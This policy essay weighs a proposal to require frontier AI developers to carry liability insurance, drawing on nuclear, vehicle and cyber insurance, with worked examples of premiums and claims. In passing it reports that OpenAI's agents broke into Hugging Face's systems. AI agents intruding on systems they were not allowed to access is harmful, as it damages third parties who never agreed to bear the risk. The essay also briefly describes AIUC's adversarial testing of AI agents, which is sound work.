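In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would then both assess a developer's systems and pay for the harm those systems do to other people. Weil argues that insurers would judge frontier AI better than the licensed auditors that several American bills favour, because an insurer that misjudges a risk finds out when the claims arrive.

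### An assessor that pays for its mistakes

Weil's argument starts from the incentive created when developers pay their auditors. An auditor that clears a dangerous model may lose some of its reputation, or even its licence, but it doesn't compensate the victims. Officials could threaten to take licences away from lenient auditors, but to identify them they would have to second-guess the auditors' technical judgements. If the government had people who could do that, Weil says, it would have much less reason to leave the work to private auditors.

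An insurer pays out more than it collects if it charges too little, and loses the developer's business if it charges too much. It is liable for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to insist on repairs. It could still hire an outside evaluator to run the tests, but the evaluator would then work for an insurer that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay.

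The insurance has to be compulsory because a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion has little reason to buy cover for $200 billion of damage, because bankruptcy would spare it the last $150 billion.

Supporters of licensed auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products and which manufacturers pay to test them. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 as a bureau backed by fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. UL earned its authority while it answered to those insurers. He thinks testing paid for by manufacturers still works because a bad appliance would usually hurt the people who buy it, so they demand real tests. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who bought nothing from the developer. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract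 with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

Vehicle-safety ratings are a closer parallel. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which cars people drive, but the driver's insurer pays for their injuries and so wants accurate ratings. Car insurers can also check the ratings against a huge number of crashes, but an insurer of a few AI developers would have no such record.

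### What claims would add to a list of incidents

An insurer and its customer have to agree on which events a policy covers. The insurer then records what each event cost, and it knows how many customers it covered and for how long. Public lists of AI incidents usually lack all of this information.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents for customer service, and sets its premiums on an evaluator's advice. The figures are invented:

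| | Forecast | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 20 | 40 |
| Average claim | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Total claims | $1.0 million | $2.4 million |
| Premiums | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Claims as a share of premiums | 50% | 120% |

If the forecast had been right and the claims were independent, the chance of 40 or more claims would have been below 1 in 10,000. One year of claims is therefore enough to show that the evaluator's estimate was too low. If several evaluators advised the insurer, the insurer could also compare the claims from the customers each evaluator had cleared.

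A premium also turns a vague verdict into a number. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports from conversations with insurers that a few of them might cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. For $300 million of cover, that is $18 million to $30 million a year. If half of the premium is meant for claims and every claim is for the full amount, the insurer is allowing for a 3% to 5% chance of a claim each year. Its real estimate may be lower, because insurers charge extra when they are unsure.

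Claims are a slower and less complete record than the example suggests. Insurers and customers often dispute whether a policy covers an event. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most cyber policies require an unauthorised human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face don't clearly fit either description. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and didn't settle until January 2024, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

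Liability claims also measure what a company had to pay, which can be much less than the harm it did. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cyber insurers whose lawyers sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings, even with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer that did the same would pay fewer claims, and the evaluator it relied on would look more accurate than it was.

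The claims may not be independent either. If all 1,000 businesses use the same underlying model, one fault could cause hundreds of claims in a week after years with hardly any. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence on a few models the clearest genuinely new problem in insuring AI.

### Setting a price before the first loss

Insurers can set a price before they have seen any losses. They covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history, and sold cyber insurance while the data was still being collected. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required owners of American nuclear reactors to carry insurance, and insurers pooled their money to cover reactors that had never melted down.

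The nuclear premiums are the best evidence that insurers can judge a rare danger well. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (1981), Chernick, Fairley and colleagues used the premiums to work out the accident rate that insurers were assuming. Trout reports that it was about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. That was 50 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study, and a later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The figure also falls within the range that Minarick and Kukielka estimated in 1982 from near misses.

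But a premium includes a margin for doubt, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed. They also shared a government-approved monopoly, so they could overcharge without losing customers. At one accident every 400 reactor-years, America's roughly 100 reactors would have had one about every four years, but none has had one since Three Mile Island in 1979, though the reactors did become safer over that time. The premiums are fairly good evidence that the insurers weren't lenient, but weaker evidence that they were accurate.

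For AI, insurers can use test results in place of losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm where Trout now works, certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. One of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, used to be chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025). He and his co-founder Rune Kvist describe the method in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIUC checks a company's safeguards against its own standard, attacks the company's AI agent in many ways, and counts how often each kind of attack works. Insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can combine those costs with the attack success rates. Some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and repairs often cut that rate by 90%. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter.

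An insurer might use such tests to set a price. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to trick a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's data, 2% of the test attacks succeeded, and a leak costs $10,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $200,000 a year. The 1,000 is a guess, and real attackers may be better than the testers. If 10% of them succeed, the insurer will pay about $1 million and learn of its mistake within the year. The insurer can do the same calculation for a test of whether an AI would help someone build a biological weapon, but it may wait centuries for a claim to check the answer against.

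AIUC's customers pay for their own certificates, so this is another developer-pays arrangement. Kvist responds that AIUC will have money at stake, whereas credit raters risked only trust. Its partner insurers will pay it according to their profits on the policies, so it will earn little or nothing if losses are large. This arrangement is sensible for claims that arrive while AIUC is still in business.

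### A trillion-dollar loss and a two-billion-dollar insurer

Weil concedes that the argument fails for the most extreme risks. An insurer can't pay out more than it has, so any damage beyond its capital has no effect on the premium. If *p* is the yearly chance of an event, *L* the damage and *K* the insurer's capital, then

> expected payout = *p* × (the smaller of *L* and *K*)

Suppose an insurer with $2 billion of capital covers one developer against three dangers:

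| Event | Yearly chance | Damage | Insurer pays | Expected damage a year | Expected payout a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data breach | 10% | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Failure of a power grid | 1% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $2 billion | $1,000 million | $2 million |
| Total | | | | $1,030 million | $32 million |

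The pandemic accounts for 97% of the expected damage but only 6% of the expected payout. If the insurer put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the premium would hardly change. The same tenfold error about data breaches would cut the expected payout by 28% and show up in the claims within a few years. A rival that ignored pandemics could charge about $2 million less and would probably make money for centuries.

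Weil slightly overstates the case in saying that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. In this example, the expected loss from the pandemic is $10,000 a year for an auditor worth $10 million and $2 million a year for the insurer. But both sums are tiny next to the expected damage of $1 billion a year.

Trout is more hopeful. He argues that insurers are well suited to rare disasters, because an insurer with a lot of money at stake can control such losses only by studying the danger in advance and insisting on strong safeguards. He would require cover of perhaps $2 billion or more for named catastrophes, and would like the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He also finds that insurers handle dangers well when they have thought about them, but very badly when they haven't. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19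 fairly well, while business interruption insurers took heavy losses. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

Even an insurer with unlimited capital could not supply the missing record of catastrophes. If it had a trillion dollars, its expected payout would rise to $1,030 million a year, and it would care a great deal about the pandemic. But it would still wait an average of 1,000 years before a claim tested its estimate.

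### Damages for near misses and other remedies

Weil proposes four remedies for these extreme risks. One is to make every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as reactor owners must after an accident at any reactor. Ten developers with $100 billion each could then together cover $1 trillion, and each would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. Sharing the costs improves incentives but doesn't directly produce evidence. It might lead to some if developers demanded to inspect one another's safety work before agreeing to the arrangement.

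Another option is a public backstop, in which the government pays for losses too large for private insurers. Congress created one for terrorism in 2002, with a limit of $100 billion a year. A backstop compensates victims, but it doesn't show whether anyone's risk estimate was right, and it may encourage carelessness if the government doesn't charge for it. CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which private insurance pays first, then the industry, then the government.

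Damages for near misses would create evidence as well as incentives. When a developer nearly causes a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages large enough to reflect the harm it risked. If one in 100 near misses led to the trillion-dollar pandemic, the damages for each near miss should be $10 billion. At a 0.1% yearly risk of the pandemic, the developer would have a near miss about once every ten years. The insurer could pay only $2 billion of the $10 billion, but its expected payout would be about $200 million a year instead of $2 million. Each case would also make a court examine what had happened and how much worse it could have been.

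Courts would find it as hard as anyone else to judge how near a miss was. California and some other states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so unless the law changed, the developer would pay them itself and they would not appear in an insurer's claims. Large awards might also discourage developers from looking for near misses or disclosing them.

Weil's remaining remedy would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. This is the most promising remedy for detecting leniency because it doesn't require waiting for an accident. If an insurer publishes a risk estimate of 0.01% but records 0.1% in its internal files, a regulator or court can find the mismatch, much as Griffin and Tang did when they compared a credit rater's models with the grades it gave. An honest but mistaken estimate wouldn't count as false, so the remedy wouldn't catch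 incompetent insurers, and dishonest ones might learn not to put their doubts in writing.

### What insurers sold and refused in 2026

Nobody has yet built such a system, and many insurers are moving away from covering AI. More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never apply their exclusions, and AIG, for example, says it has no plans to.

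A small market for AI cover is growing alongside the exclusions. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI sells cover of up to $25 million for failures such as invented facts, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. These limits are far below the $2 billion in the example. Even ordinary lawsuits can exceed what insurers will cover, as when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

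Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover itself. A captive would satisfy a badly written insurance law while leaving the developer to assess its own risk. Trout would not let developers use one to meet the insurance requirement.

Most AI losses that insurers do pay for probably aren't counted as AI losses. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites an industry report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers are likely to record a loss under such a policy as a cyber or negligence claim. In a 2025 survey, insurers at Lloyd's of London said they collect little information about whether their customers use AI, so they couldn't work out a claim rate even if they counted the losses.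 AIUC, which led the industry report, sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry think the warnings are overblown and meant to promote new products.

### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Insurers mostly expect AI cover to develop as cyber cover did. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers removed digital losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber policies. They had little data for setting prices until the big breaches at companies such as Target, Sony and Equifax between 2013 and 2017. CSIS estimates that the whole process took about 20 years, which for AI would mean waiting until the mid-2040s.

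Cyber insurance became profitable without making customers much more secure. CSIS cites the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped fund more attacks. They couldn't see inside their customers' systems and never pooled their data on incidents.

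Cyber insurers' prices were nevertheless about right on average. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums, according to Trout. They set prices largely by a customer's size and industry, so they could predict total losses without knowing which of two similar companies was careless. Their pricing was well calibrated but discriminated poorly between such companies, and an AI insurer could make steady profits the same way without learning which evaluators' verdicts to trust. Cyber insurers have improved lately by scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring basic protections such as a second login step.

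CSIS concludes that insurers need licensed auditors to look inside AI companies for them. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the licensed-auditor model, paid for the report. CSIS replies to Weil that auditors would work under a public licence, which credit raters did not, and that an insurer relying on their findings would still risk its own money. This reply is reasonable for losses an insurer can afford to pay, but for a trillion-dollar catastrophe neither the auditor nor the insurer would have much to lose by being lenient.
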